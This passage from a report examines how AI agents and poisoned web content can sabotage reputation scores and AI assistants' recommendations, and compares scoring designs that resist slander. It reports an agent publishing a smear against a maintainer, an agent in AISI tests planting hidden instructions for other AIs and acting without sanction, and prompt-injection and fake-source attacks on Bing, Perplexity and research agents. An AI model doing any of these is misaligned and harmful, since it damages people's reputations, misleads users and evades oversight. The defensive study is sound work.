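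Shambaugh, in a summary that Schneier (2026) reprints in *Malicious AI*, describes the post as a personalised attack that the agent wrote and published autonomously to shame him into accepting the code. One commenter, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know this without seeing the agent's instructions. Judging by the title of one of Shambaugh's follow-up posts, which the AI Incident Database lists, the agent had an operator who later came forward. A person was therefore responsible for running the agent, but it is unclear whether they wanted the attack, tolerated it or learned of it afterwards.

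If the operator ordered the post, the agent was a cheap ghostwriter, and the case fits the cost model for someone choosing whether to attack. If the agent acted on its own, a single refusal by a volunteer set off an attack that no person had thought worth the trouble. Either way, the post publicly attacked Shambaugh's reputation. It did not involve any platform's score, but it was on the open web, where search engines and AI systems can pick it up and repeat it.

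### False reports against critics

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the best-documented case of AI in a campaign of false reports. The company banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used it to edit status reports on secret online operations against dissidents and other critics of the Chinese government.

One target was Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. According to the reports, operators posted abusive replies to his posts, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about what he had written to make X's automated systems lower his account's standing. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the wrong one.

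This combines framing with mass reporting, because the operators first tried to get the target to supply evidence against himself. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account by 29 November 2025, though it was still active the next day, and that several impostors appeared in search results. It couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the complaints or that they caused the restriction. People who write status reports also have a reason to claim success.

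In a second campaign, the operators claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan account on X, including to file false reports. The pro-Taiwan account was also still active at the end of November. The user said that false reports had at least once included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. A Chinese security official reportedly described forging documents from an American county court to get a platform to remove content, though the attempt was never completed.

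AI played a modest part in these operations. It made the paperwork and fake evidence cheaper, but people apparently still ran the campaigns. The user mentioned AI models running on the operators' own computers, which helped with monitoring, translation and writing. Yet according to one report, 300 people worked on such operations in a single province, and OpenAI estimated that the staff across China numbered at least in the hundreds. Meta's Vietnamese network had used the same basic method in 2021.

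The cost model suggests that AI agents might make complaint campaigns practical for attackers with little money. A complaint needs an account and a plausible allegation but no purchase, so the operators spent nearly all their money on identities and labour. An operation with a state budget can afford 300 people. For an angry former customer or a small rival, an agent that does a tenth of one person's work could be enough to file a hundred reports instead of giving up.

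### AI-written comments that nobody noticed

AI-written posts often reach few people. In one update, the Chinese operators counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One of these publications had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

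Campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In its February report, OpenAI had noted that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, which it attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Campaigns can write more comments for almost nothing, but they can't get an audience that cheaply.

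This low engagement is good evidence that AI doesn't make propaganda effective by itself. It is weaker evidence about scores, since a false rating or complaint can do damage without an audience as long as the system counts it. But low engagement does reduce a fake account's influence on platforms that give more weight to reviews other users find helpful, or to complaints from well-connected accounts.

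### Why there are so few documented cases

Recorded cases of agents sabotaging a score are scarce. The Taobao convictions, the umbrella attacks and the bribery at Amazon all relied on people. A smear campaign that Chinese police stopped in 2026 apparently did too. Feng reported in *Chinese police smash smear campaign targeting Alibaba, JD.com ahead of shopping festival* that the authorities in Sichuan penalised five people from a media agency. Alibaba and JD.com say that an unnamed company had hired the agency. The campaign lasted for months and included fabricated pictures of couriers' uniforms, with text suggesting that Alibaba's delivery service offered something illegal. An image generator could produce such a picture in seconds, but Feng mentions neither AI nor agents.

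Documented cases are scarce partly because a shop owner who sees a rating or a complaint can't tell whether a person or a program submitted it. The platform may know more but usually publishes only totals. OpenAI's cases are known because the operators used its product, and AISI's because the institute could read everything its agents had done. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no such record with an AI company.

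If 20 reviews already cost $100, people who wanted to damage a small firm could afford to do so without agents, and conscience or the fear of getting caught probably held most of them back. Making attacks cheaper would then add few attackers. The extortion example suggests that lower costs could matter more for people who attack in bulk, since they make a small profit on each of many victims.

Near Media's count of complaints on Google's forum about review extortion rose steeply from March 2025, when AI-written text was already cheap. The rise could mean that cheaper attacks lead criminals to target smaller victims or, more simply, that criminals copied others who were making money. Telling the two apart would take Google's records of how the reviewers' accounts were opened and operated, which it hasn't published.

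### What defenders can do with the same tools

Agents also lower the cost of checking. In the earlier example of counterfeit complaints, checking first cost the platform 120 yuan per complaint, including 100 yuan of staff time, while removing the listing unchecked cost 50. If an agent could replace the staff time with an equally reliable check for 10 yuan, for instance by writing to the trademark owner at a known address and comparing the reply with the complaint, the total would fall to 30 yuan. The platform would save money by protecting honest sellers, as it would with any equally reliable replacement for the staff time that cost less than 30 yuan.

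Volume is no longer an obstacle to reviewing complaints either, because a platform could have AI read them. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts of its models' activity that a simpler scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found all four known incidents in which the models had reached real systems during tests, and no others of similar severity. But four cases are a small test, and finding known incidents doesn't show how many unknown ones such a review would miss. Anthropic also had a complete record of its models' actions, whereas a platform sees only what an attacker does on its own site.

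Reading each review separately wouldn't help much. Google handled about 1.3 billion reviews in 2025, and a language model could read all of them for $13 million at a hypothetical price of one cent each. But evidence from Meng and colleagues suggests it would be guessing which ones were fake. Software does better when it compares accounts with one another.

Suppose a business has 20 new reviewers, each of whom has also reviewed nine of 100,000 other businesses. If they chose independently, any two of them would have about an 81 in 100,000 chance of sharing another business. The 20 reviewers form 190 pairs, so the platform should expect about 0.15 overlapping pairs, which usually means none. If 40 pairs overlap, the reviewers almost certainly have something in common besides being customers. Real customers cluster around popular places in their own town, so the platform would have to compare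 the result with what is normal for the area, but a group that had reviewed both a contractor in Los Angeles and a locksmith in Switzerland would stand out by any standard.

An attacker can escape a check for linked accounts by using each account only once, but then has to pay for identity and history every time. In the agents' example, that raises the cost per target from $12 back to $102. The check therefore helps even when it catches nobody, because the attacker loses the savings from reusing accounts.

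Using AI to sort complaints creates a weakness, because the software reads text written by outsiders and a slanderer could try to hide instructions in it. During the AISI tests, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. The sorter would be safer if it could only rank cases for a person to review and could not suspend anyone.

People still did the decisive work in the AISI incident. A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. A delay that long would be expensive for a shop attacked over a weekend.

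## Can the reputation that AI systems report be sabotaged?

When someone asks an AI assistant whether a builder or a software company is any good, the assistant usually answers in sentences, not a number. The answer still works as a reputation score because it labels the company or places it in a list, and the person may act on it. Outsiders can influence the answer without submitting a rating, because the assistant draws on text that anyone can publish.

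### Where an assistant's opinion comes from

The language model behind an assistant learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. What it has learned about a person or business stays the same until the developer retrains it. This information can be wrong even without an attack. In 2023 an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had allegedly produced the claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. The claim was false, according to *AI Gossip* (2025), a paper on the harm that such statements do.

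An attacker could also plant false text for future models to learn from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists defaming real people as one possible goal. The planted text has to survive the developer's scraping and quality filters, and repeatedly rewriting it with GPT-4.1 did not significantly improve its chances. The attacker must also wait for the developer to train a new model.

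An attacker can influence an AI assistant's answers faster if the assistant searches the web. Many assistants turn a question into search queries, read short excerpts from the results, sometimes open whole pages, and write an answer from what they find. A new page can therefore affect an answer as soon as a search returns it.

Some assistants also keep notes about each user. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant false notes, such as a record that the user once read about a cryptocurrency exchange misusing its customers' money. The false note would affect only the answers that user gets, so it suits an attacker who wants to influence a particular buyer or investor.

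A few pages can dominate an assistant's answer because it reads only what the search returns. Suppose it reads ten results. If hundreds of pages discuss the target, the attacker's pages have to outrank most of them to have any effect. If only three pages mention the target, seven false ones can fill the rest of the list.

The marketing agency Seer Interactive found something similar when it tracked AI answers about itself for three months. The phrase "high account manager turnover" appeared 67 times, and the agency traced it to a single negative review, the only one it had on three different sites. Those sites had been on the fourth or fifth page of Google's results, where hardly anyone looks, but they now turned up in 38 percent of the answers. The reviewer may well have been honest, but someone who posted a false review on three sites could get the same result.

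Assistants can depend on a few pages even when there are many others. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report, on 176 questions across 11 topics. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages they retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users supply the content. For each agent, in at least 10 of the 11 topics, at least one of these user-generated pages came up for more than one question. An attacker who adds a comment to one of these recurring pages doesn't need to guess how anyone will phrase a question.

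### False claims about an invented man

Reboot Online, a British agency that helps clients appear in AI answers (generative engine optimisation, or GEO), ran the most direct public test of slander. Sissons's *Negative GEO experiment* describes how the agency invented a man named Fred Brazeal and checked that neither Google nor the main AI models knew of him. It published false profiles of him on ten existing third-party websites, accusing him of unethical marketing and mentioning legal action and a whistleblower. For several months, a tracking tool put the same questions about him to 11 AI models several times a day.

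After a few weeks, two of the 11 AI systems began to cite the websites. Perplexity repeated the accusations, with mild qualifiers such as "is reported as". ChatGPT mentioned the accusations but added that the sources were doubtful and that no mainstream outlet supported the claims. The other nine, which included Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, never mentioned Brazeal.

BHGEO Research's *Reboot Online Confirms* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, dates the publication to January 2026 and calls this kind of sabotage "alarmingly easy", but the results don't support that. An unknown person is the easiest target, since no true information competes with the false, yet only one model in 11 repeated the accusations without challenging them.

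The other nine systems didn't repeat the accusations, but that doesn't show that they would resist an attack. They may have filtered out the accusations as unreliable, or they may never have found the pages. Reboot could have tested which explanation was right by publishing harmless facts about a second invented person on the same sites. If the nine systems had repeated those facts, that would have suggested that they had found the accusations about Brazeal and filtered them out.

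Reboot also concludes that coverage in authoritative publications protects a reputation, and sells a service that helps brands get such coverage. The conclusion is plausible, since ChatGPT's answers cited the lack of such coverage as a reason for doubt. The experiment didn't test it, because Brazeal had no favourable coverage.

Another company's experiment makes the silent models look less safe. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand called Xarumei. A fake investigation on the blogging site Medium contradicted the brand's official FAQ. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all gave more weight to the investigation than to the FAQ, and repeated the investigation's false details about the founder and location. Ahrefs sells search marketing tools, so it also benefits from worried customers.

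It is often sensible to trust an outside investigation over a company's own account, since a dishonest company would deny everything. The assistants' mistake was treating a blog post as an investigation. The same mistake could harm a small business with little independent coverage, because its own website may be the only source that contradicts the false claims.

### Making a model rank a competitor lower

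Ordinary search engines offer few ways to push down somebody else's page. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr wrote that they knew of no clear way to do it except removing links to the page or framing its owner for cheating. A language model reads several competing pages together, so text on one page can change how the model treats the others.

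Researchers built web pages for fictitious products and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend one. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras. After they hid instructions to the model on the first camera's page, Bing recommended it 2.5 times as often as the second. The second camera therefore lost at least 60 percent of its recommendations, although nothing about it had changed.

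Another test put hidden instructions to cite one invented newspaper and ignore the others on a page unrelated to that newspaper. Bing followed them at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent when the hidden text was on the promoted product's own page. Perplexity followed them much more often than Bing did. In 80 percent of the successful attacks, Bing's answer did not mention the page with the hidden text, so the owner of a suppressed newspaper could not have traced the attack from the answer.

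The researchers had told the assistants to search the researchers' own website, which guaranteed that the model would see the attack. They reported the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was adding protections.

Later studies suggest that hidden instructions have largely stopped working, while false evidence still works. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) inserted fabricated pages into real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, to get AI assistants to recommend a particular product or service. Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases across 13 models. One page posing as an institution succeeded in 14 percent, three apparently independent sources in 25 percent, and three sources that cited one another in 37 percent.

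Adding distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not. Across all attacks, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply when the search engine returns the attacker's pages, which a real attacker would still have to achieve.

In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) got higher rates by letting an attacking program revise its text up to 20 times. The program edited one saved web page that already mentioned the chosen business, and Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then ranked that business against real competitors. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful texts worked about 80 percent of the time on average when reused in new sessions. Plain claims that the business ranked first generally did better than instructions to the model.

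Chen and colleagues also tested Haiku, and attacks on it succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time. The repeated attempts probably explain part of the difference, but differences in measurement may also contribute. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ranking attacks under the same conditions and found that the choice of evaluation script alone changed the measured gains fivefold. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor way to compare models.

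All these later attacks promote somebody, so they hurt competitors only by displacing them, as in a trust graph. An attacker would have to lift five other hotels above the top one to push it off a list of five. Displacement is a clumsy way to damage a particular target, but it does a business a lot of harm if the assistant names only one or two.

Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller intervention, adding about 13 words that promoted an invented business or product to the search excerpt of one frequently retrieved page, without changing the live web. With one of the three agents, the page came up in 61 percent of runs and the final report named the invented entity in 31 percent. Success also depended on the topic. When the altered page came up, the agents named an invented roadside-assistance service in at least two-thirds of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30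 percent.

Detection results also differ between studies. Nimase and colleagues found that a language model could tell every effective attack in their comparison from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found that simple filters did not reliably catch their additions, perhaps because a 13-word recommendation reads like any other comment. Ignoring all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

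None of these later studies measured how often a planted accusation makes a model advise against a real business. Accusations might work less often than praise if models require more evidence for serious charges, as ChatGPT's answers about Brazeal suggest. But a model's caution could also make slander easier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a planted product, but it rejected OpenClaw, a genuine program, in 8 of 10 cases without any attack. A model that is slow to recommend may need only a weak warning to advise against someone. Tests that count wrongly rejected businesses as well as wrongly recommended ones would show which effect is stronger.

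Chen and colleagues point out that such caution can also hurt a whole category. If someone floods a market with fake brands, a cautious assistant may steer users away from the real ones too.

### The campaign that eFAQ reported

In June 2026 eFAQ, which sells access to public records such as vehicle histories and property data, said that attackers were already doing this to it. Its press release, *eFAQ Publishes Investigation Into Alleged Scam Activity and Coordinated Reputation Attacks* (CyberNewswire, 2026), describes dozens of accounts that posted nearly identical accusations of hidden subscriptions and unauthorised charges on several platforms, including Reddit, Quora and Facebook. According to eFAQ, most of the accounts were only days old and disappeared soon afterwards. It adds that Reddit's moderators removed many of the posts and suspended accounts, and that similar accounts had attacked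 unrelated companies.

The release says that coordinated posts can influence AI summaries, but in describing the campaign, it mentions only "potential AI system influence" and never shows an AI assistant repeating the accusations. There is therefore no published evidence, even from eFAQ, that the attack reached AI answers.

The rest also comes from the company. BriefGlance's *AI's Credibility Crisis* (2026) reports more than 60 accounts, but it repeats eFAQ's version of events and presents no checks of its own. It describes an "expert consensus" on what experts "would likely conclude" but names no experts.

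New accounts that post similar text and then vanish are eFAQ's best evidence, because they suggest coordination. The lack of receipts or support tickets means little, because genuine customers rarely attach them to a complaint. A consent box on the payment page doesn't prove that nobody felt misled. Moderators can also remove posts for breaking authenticity rules without deciding whether the accusations are true. A company with many real complaints would have a good reason to blame a smear campaign, just as a shop caught brushing would blame a rival.

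There is better evidence that people post on Reddit to influence AI answers. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a biohacking forum said that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were covertly posting product promotions there so that chatbots would pick them up. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case with 460 questions about supplements. Altering one search result made an agent recommend an invented compound in 10 percent of its reports.

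Coordinated posts have also put a false statement about a real person into an AI answer. In June 2026, Reddit users posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI summary briefly repeated the claim, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world, but that didn't prevent the error, which may be because few other pages cover a claim about something that has just happened. A false accusation against a business could spread the same way if it described a recent event.

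### Reputation scores for AI agents

AI agents have started to hire and pay one another, so they need reputation scores. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which agents register an identity and receive feedback. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all registry activity on Ethereum and two compatible networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May. By then the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 feedback records.

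Any account may rate an agent unless it belongs to the agent's owner or an authorised operator. Reviewers don't have to register, pay a deposit or have dealt with the agent. They can attach proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it, and at least 98.7 percent of records on each network declared neither a payment nor a task. The ban on rating one's own agent doesn't prevent slander, because it doesn't restrict ratings of other people's agents.

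The registry also sets almost no limit on the size of a rating. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, a single rating can move the mean to any value t:

v = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower its mean to zero, and the registry accepts numbers of far larger magnitude.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this, but not other slander. As with star ratings, an attacker could still lower the mean of n ratings from m to t by adding k = n(m − t)/t ratings of zero. Lowering the same agent's mean to 90 would take 171 zeros, which would cost about 46 cents on Base and $9.40 on Ethereum at the median prices that Xiong and colleagues measured. A single zero would lower the mean of an agent with one perfect rating to 50.

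Honest reviewers can do similar damage by accident, because the standard doesn't set a rating scale. On Ethereum, some reviews used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a plain average would treat 4 out of 5 as 4 out of 100. On Base, 2,946 records labeled "trade" had a value of zero, which apparently meant "false" rather than "bad".

ERC-8004 was not designed for users to rely on a plain average. The registry's summary function requires users to name the reviewers to include, much as PGP relies on people the user has chosen to trust. Users can also count only one type of feedback or get a score from an outside service. But most users would need someone to tell them which reviewers are reliable, and the reviewer ratings that its designers expected don't exist yet.

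Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged groups of reviewers with a common funder and recalculated the agents' scores without those reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
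| Rated agents left without any feedback once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged feedback on agents that also had other feedback, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

A common funder doesn't prove common control, since an exchange or another company can be the first to send money to many separate people. The way some groups of accounts behave is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, and each of them gave a score of 100 to ten agents.

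The flagged feedback lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain, but this is weak evidence of slander. In one group, 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 records, nearly three-quarters of which gave a score of 70. A bulk rating of 70 raises an agent with poor feedback and lowers one with excellent feedback, whether or not anyone intended harm. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the activity to automated seeding of reputations. They also found only 20 negative values among about 123,000 records on Base, so few people there can have tried to drastically lower a score with one extreme rating. Slander that used ratings within the normal range would be harder to spot.

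The damage may also stay on one network. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two sets of scores were unrelated. That limits a slanderer's reach, but it also means a good record on one network can't correct a false one on another.

Attackers may simply have had little to gain so far. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median agent had received about 70 cents in total. That is about 259 times the price of one feedback record, but still a small reward for displacing a competitor. If agents begin to handle larger sums, the reward for ruining a competitor will grow, while the price of a false rating will stay the same unless the registry changes its rules.

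## Which scoring designs limit the damage?

In the agent registries, any account can submit a false rating for a few cents or less. Designers can make slander harder by restricting which evidence counts, limiting how far each rater can move a score, or softening the penalty when a score falls. Most of these measures also silence some people with genuine complaints.

### Restricting what counts

The most drastic rule is to count only positive evidence. EigenTrust does this, so Mark's thousand complaints left Tom's score unchanged, but it also treats a seller with 900 bad ratings the same as a stranger. A plain count of good ratings would be worse, because a shop that had satisfied 1,000 customers and cheated 500 would outrank an honest shop with 800 satisfied customers. An attacker could also still lower the target's rank by praising its rivals.

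A milder rule takes reputation points from people who criticize others. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) gives the example of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where a voter loses one reputation point for voting down an answer. That may discourage casual spite, but an account with 1,000 points has enough for 1,000 such votes. Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, gives more weight to voters who hold more of its currency, so a rich attacker can buy influence. Bots do much of the down-voting there.

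Prost's own design, an unbuilt scientific publishing network called MagMell, makes critics stake some of their reputation on what they say. In simulations, the system could rarely settle criticism because the necessary evidence was seldom available. Honest warnings therefore rarely count if criticism has no effect until it is settled, but if it takes effect at once, slander can damage a reputation and the slanderer rarely loses the stake.

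Requiring a completed purchase makes each false rating more expensive. In the earlier cost model, it raised the cost of an attack by AI agents from $102 to $702. The umbrella shop's attackers got around such a requirement by claiming refunds. Ignoring ratings on refunded orders would have made them pay for every umbrella, but it would also exclude customers who return faulty goods, who have more reason than most to warn others. A marketplace could instead count ratings on refunded orders only after the goods have been returned. This would keep many of those warnings and still exclude buyers who kept both the umbrella and the money. The purchase requirement also excludes people who never bought anything, such as someone a roofer threatened while they were negotiating a price.

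A stricter version accepts feedback only with the target's consent. The target has to consent before the deal, when neither side knows how it will turn out, because every cheat would refuse after seeing the feedback. This works for a builder who meets each client, but a shop that gets 300 orders in a few hours can't vet its buyers.

For guilt by association, the equivalent rule is to count only links that the target created. It stopped Mark's payments from raising Tom's risk score, but it also ignored the incoming payments that reveal an account collecting stolen money for a gang. A compromise is to give incoming links less weight. If each incoming payment from a stranger counted as a tenth of an ordinary link, Mark would need 134 bad payments instead of 14 to push Tom, who has eight ordinary partners, above the 0.5 limit. A gang's collecting account with two ordinary partners and 100 bad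 payments would still have a risk of 0.65. The lower weight fails if the attacker can make ten times as many payments, or if forged records make the target appear to have sent the money.

### Ignoring suspect evidence

A platform that finds fake orders at a shop can remove them from the shop's sales figures without punishing the shop. That takes away a rival's reward for framing the shop, but it also takes away the penalty that deters shops from faking their own orders.

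Cheats would still lose the money they spent on fake orders, however. Suppose a shop buys n fake orders at a cost of c each, which bring it an extra profit of G if nobody notices. If the platform detects them with probability d, the shop's expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − d) × G − n × c

Suppose 1,500 fake orders cost 12,000 yuan and would bring in 50,000 yuan if nobody noticed. Cheating is profitable on average only if the platform catches less than 76 percent of it. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the cheater loses 7,000 yuan on average even without a penalty. At 50 percent, the cheater gains 13,000 yuan on average, so the platform needs a penalty to deter cheating.

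Better detectors also flag framed shops more reliably, as the example of the two detectors on the imaginary marketplace showed. So the platforms where framing works best are often the ones that could most easily do without the penalty.

The same approach would have helped the Serbian news outlets that received thousands of fake followers, because Meta could have deleted the followers and left the accounts open. But ignoring fake orders would not have saved the umbrella shop, because the refunds and bad reviews did the damage. The approach also doesn't work for a single complaint that goods are counterfeit, since the platform can't ignore it without first deciding that it is false.

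### Waiting for a person to check

A platform can also delay a penalty until a person has reviewed the case. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, h the daily harm a guilty seller does to customers, and l the daily loss to an innocent seller who is suspended. During the review, the expected daily harm is p × h if the platform waits and (1 − p) × l if it suspends the seller. If 40 percent of accusations are true, waiting does less harm when l is more than two-thirds of h. A platform could reasonably wait before removing a phone case listing but act at once on a complaint about contaminated medicine.

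The platform may still prefer to penalize the target before a reviewer checks the evidence, because it pays for the check. The check helps only if the reviewer looks beyond the order records that misled the software and consults a source the attacker couldn't fake or bribe, such as the real trademark owner. An appeal can include the same check, but by then the target has already lost sales.

A smaller first penalty, such as a Korean bank's hold on the suspicious deposit alone, reduces the need to wait.

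### Averages that resist extreme ratings

False low ratings can hurt a business even without a penalty, because they immediately lower its average. A median, the middle value when all ratings are in order, changes less in response to a few extreme ratings. So does a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

The table shows what happens when an attacker adds false one-star ratings to a shop that has 70 five-star, 20 four-star and 10 three-star ratings. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 20 percent of ratings.

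| | No false ratings | 20 false ratings | 50 false ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.60 | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.83 | 4.56 | 3.67 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 4 |

After 20 false ratings, the mean has fallen by 0.6 stars and the trimmed mean by less than 0.3. The trimmed mean falls because trimming removes false ratings in place of some threes and fours, which then count toward the average. Once there are more than 25 false ratings, some of them are counted too. The median stays at 5 until the 40th false rating, which lowers it to 4.5, and the 41st lowers it to 4.

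Neither method can distinguish false ratings from true ones. If 20 customers had truthfully reported that the shop sold them dangerous goods, the median would still be 5. A shop that completely satisfied 60 customers and cheated the other 40 would also have a median of 5, although its mean would be 3.4. Most good shops would also have the same median, so a marketplace that sorted by it would need another way to break ties.

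Trimmed means and medians give the least protection to businesses with few ratings, which false ratings harm most. A business with two fives and a four has too few ratings for a trimmed mean to drop any, and three false one-star ratings would pull its median down from 5 to 2.5. A platform can protect such businesses better by mixing in imaginary ratings at the typical level for their trade. With ten imaginary ratings of 4.4, this business would start at 4.46, and one false one-star rating would lower its score to 4.21. Without them, it would fall from 4.67 to 3.75. The drawback is that excellent and terrible new businesses both take longer to stand out.

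Some designs that limit self-promotion make slander easier. Prost studied scores equal to the lowest of several signals, so that inflating one signal doesn't help a cheat. In simulations on synthetic data, fake networks, collusion rings and floods of machine-written papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small scale, although honest accounts' scores also matched their quality less well. But under this rule, an attacker can sharply reduce someone's score by lowering one signal. If an account scores 0.8 on five signals and an attacker pushes one down to 0.2, the average falls to 0.68, while the minimum falls to 0.2.

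### SumUp: bounding votes by attack edges

A robust average limits the effect of each rating but not the number of raters. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that limits how many false votes an attacker can get counted, however many fake identities cast them. It uses a trust graph in which a link needs the consent of both users, and it relies on links between attackers and honest users being hard to get.

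A trusted user, the collector, gathers the votes on something, such as Tom's shop. Each vote has to travel along links from the voter to the collector and uses up one unit of capacity on every link it crosses. If every link could carry one vote, an attacker with five attack edges could never get more than five votes through. But a collector with two links could then receive only two votes in total. SumUp therefore widens the links close to the collector. Suppose Ella is the collector and trusts Ann and Ben:

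1. Ella hands out six tickets, three to Ann and three to Ben.
2. Ann keeps one ticket and passes one to each of two people she trusts. Ben does the same.
3. Those four people keep their tickets, so nobody further away gets any.
4. Ella's own links can each carry three votes. Every other link can carry one vote more than the number of tickets that passed along it, so links beyond the ticket holders carry one vote each.
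5. The system looks for routes from the voters to Ella and counts as many votes as the links can carry.

Suppose Mark has tricked someone outside this circle into trusting him and has opened a thousand accounts that link to him and to each other. All their votes have to cross the one link into the honest part of the network. That link carries one vote, so SumUp counts one. If Ann had trusted Mark directly and given him a ticket, he could have got two votes through.

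SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number whenever the votes it collects exceed half the tickets. An attacker can raise the number of tickets only slightly, because the false votes that get through are limited. If the number of tickets is small compared with the size of the network, most attack edges lie outside the circle of ticket holders. This is the basis for a proof that the expected number of false votes per attack edge is close to one.

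The SumUp experiments added 100 attack edges at random to copies of the YouTube and Flickr social networks and to a synthetic network of three million users. An average attack edge let through about one false vote, even when a tenth of honest users voted. SumUp counted more than 90 percent of honest votes when fewer than 1 percent of users voted, and more than 80 percent when a tenth did.

In a comparison with SumUp on the YouTube network, SybilLimit let through about 30 false votes per attack edge. SybilLimit is an earlier system that uses the trust graph to decide which accounts to admit, regardless of what they later vote on. An attacker who needed 20 false ratings to take the example shop from 4.6 to 4.0 stars could do it with one attack edge under SybilLimit, but would need about 20 under SumUp.

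The guarantee holds on average across collectors and can fail badly for an unlucky one. In the worst case tested, one of the collector's four links was an attack edge. The attacker got 800 false votes through on the first item, against 400 honest voters. After the collector marked them as false, 97 got through on the next item, and after 12 rounds of such feedback SumUp had cut 90 percent of the attack edges, though this would have done little for a shop that was the first item.

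This feedback can also penalise honest people by association. An attacker can easily replace a punished Sybil (a fake identity), so SumUp penalises every link along the false vote's route, including links between honest people. It penalises wide links less and slowly restores links it has cut. In the worst-case test, it still counted more than 80 percent of honest votes throughout.

SumUp also needs a trust graph that includes most voters. On Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, only about 15 percent of accounts were in the main connected part of the network. Those accounts cast 88 percent of the votes, so most votes could in principle reach a collector, but SumUp would have missed many of the others. Most marketplace customers have no links to each other. SumUp also would not have stopped the umbrella attackers' paid helpers if they were real people with real friends, because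 each helper would have added attack edges.

Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on Digg's past votes. It counted fewer than half the votes for about 800 popular stories. In a manual check of 30 of these, 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. Digg didn't reveal who had cast negative votes, so the test covers promotion and not slander. SumUp's limit on counted votes applies to both.

### Hitting time: limiting harm to the attacker's own contribution

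Other designs use a trust graph to score the accounts themselves. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) proposed a small change to PageRank. An account's score is the probability that a random walk reaches it before jumping to a new start, rather than the share of time the walk spends there. What the walk does after its first visit doesn't affect the score, so an account can't raise its score by changing its own links.

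The method also limits slander. Mark can affect only walks that reach him before they reach Tom. Hopcroft and Sheldon call the probability of such a walk reaching both before it jumps Mark's influence on Tom, and prove that, without Sybils, Mark can't lower Tom's score by more than this:

new score of Tom ≥ old score of Tom − influence of Mark on Tom

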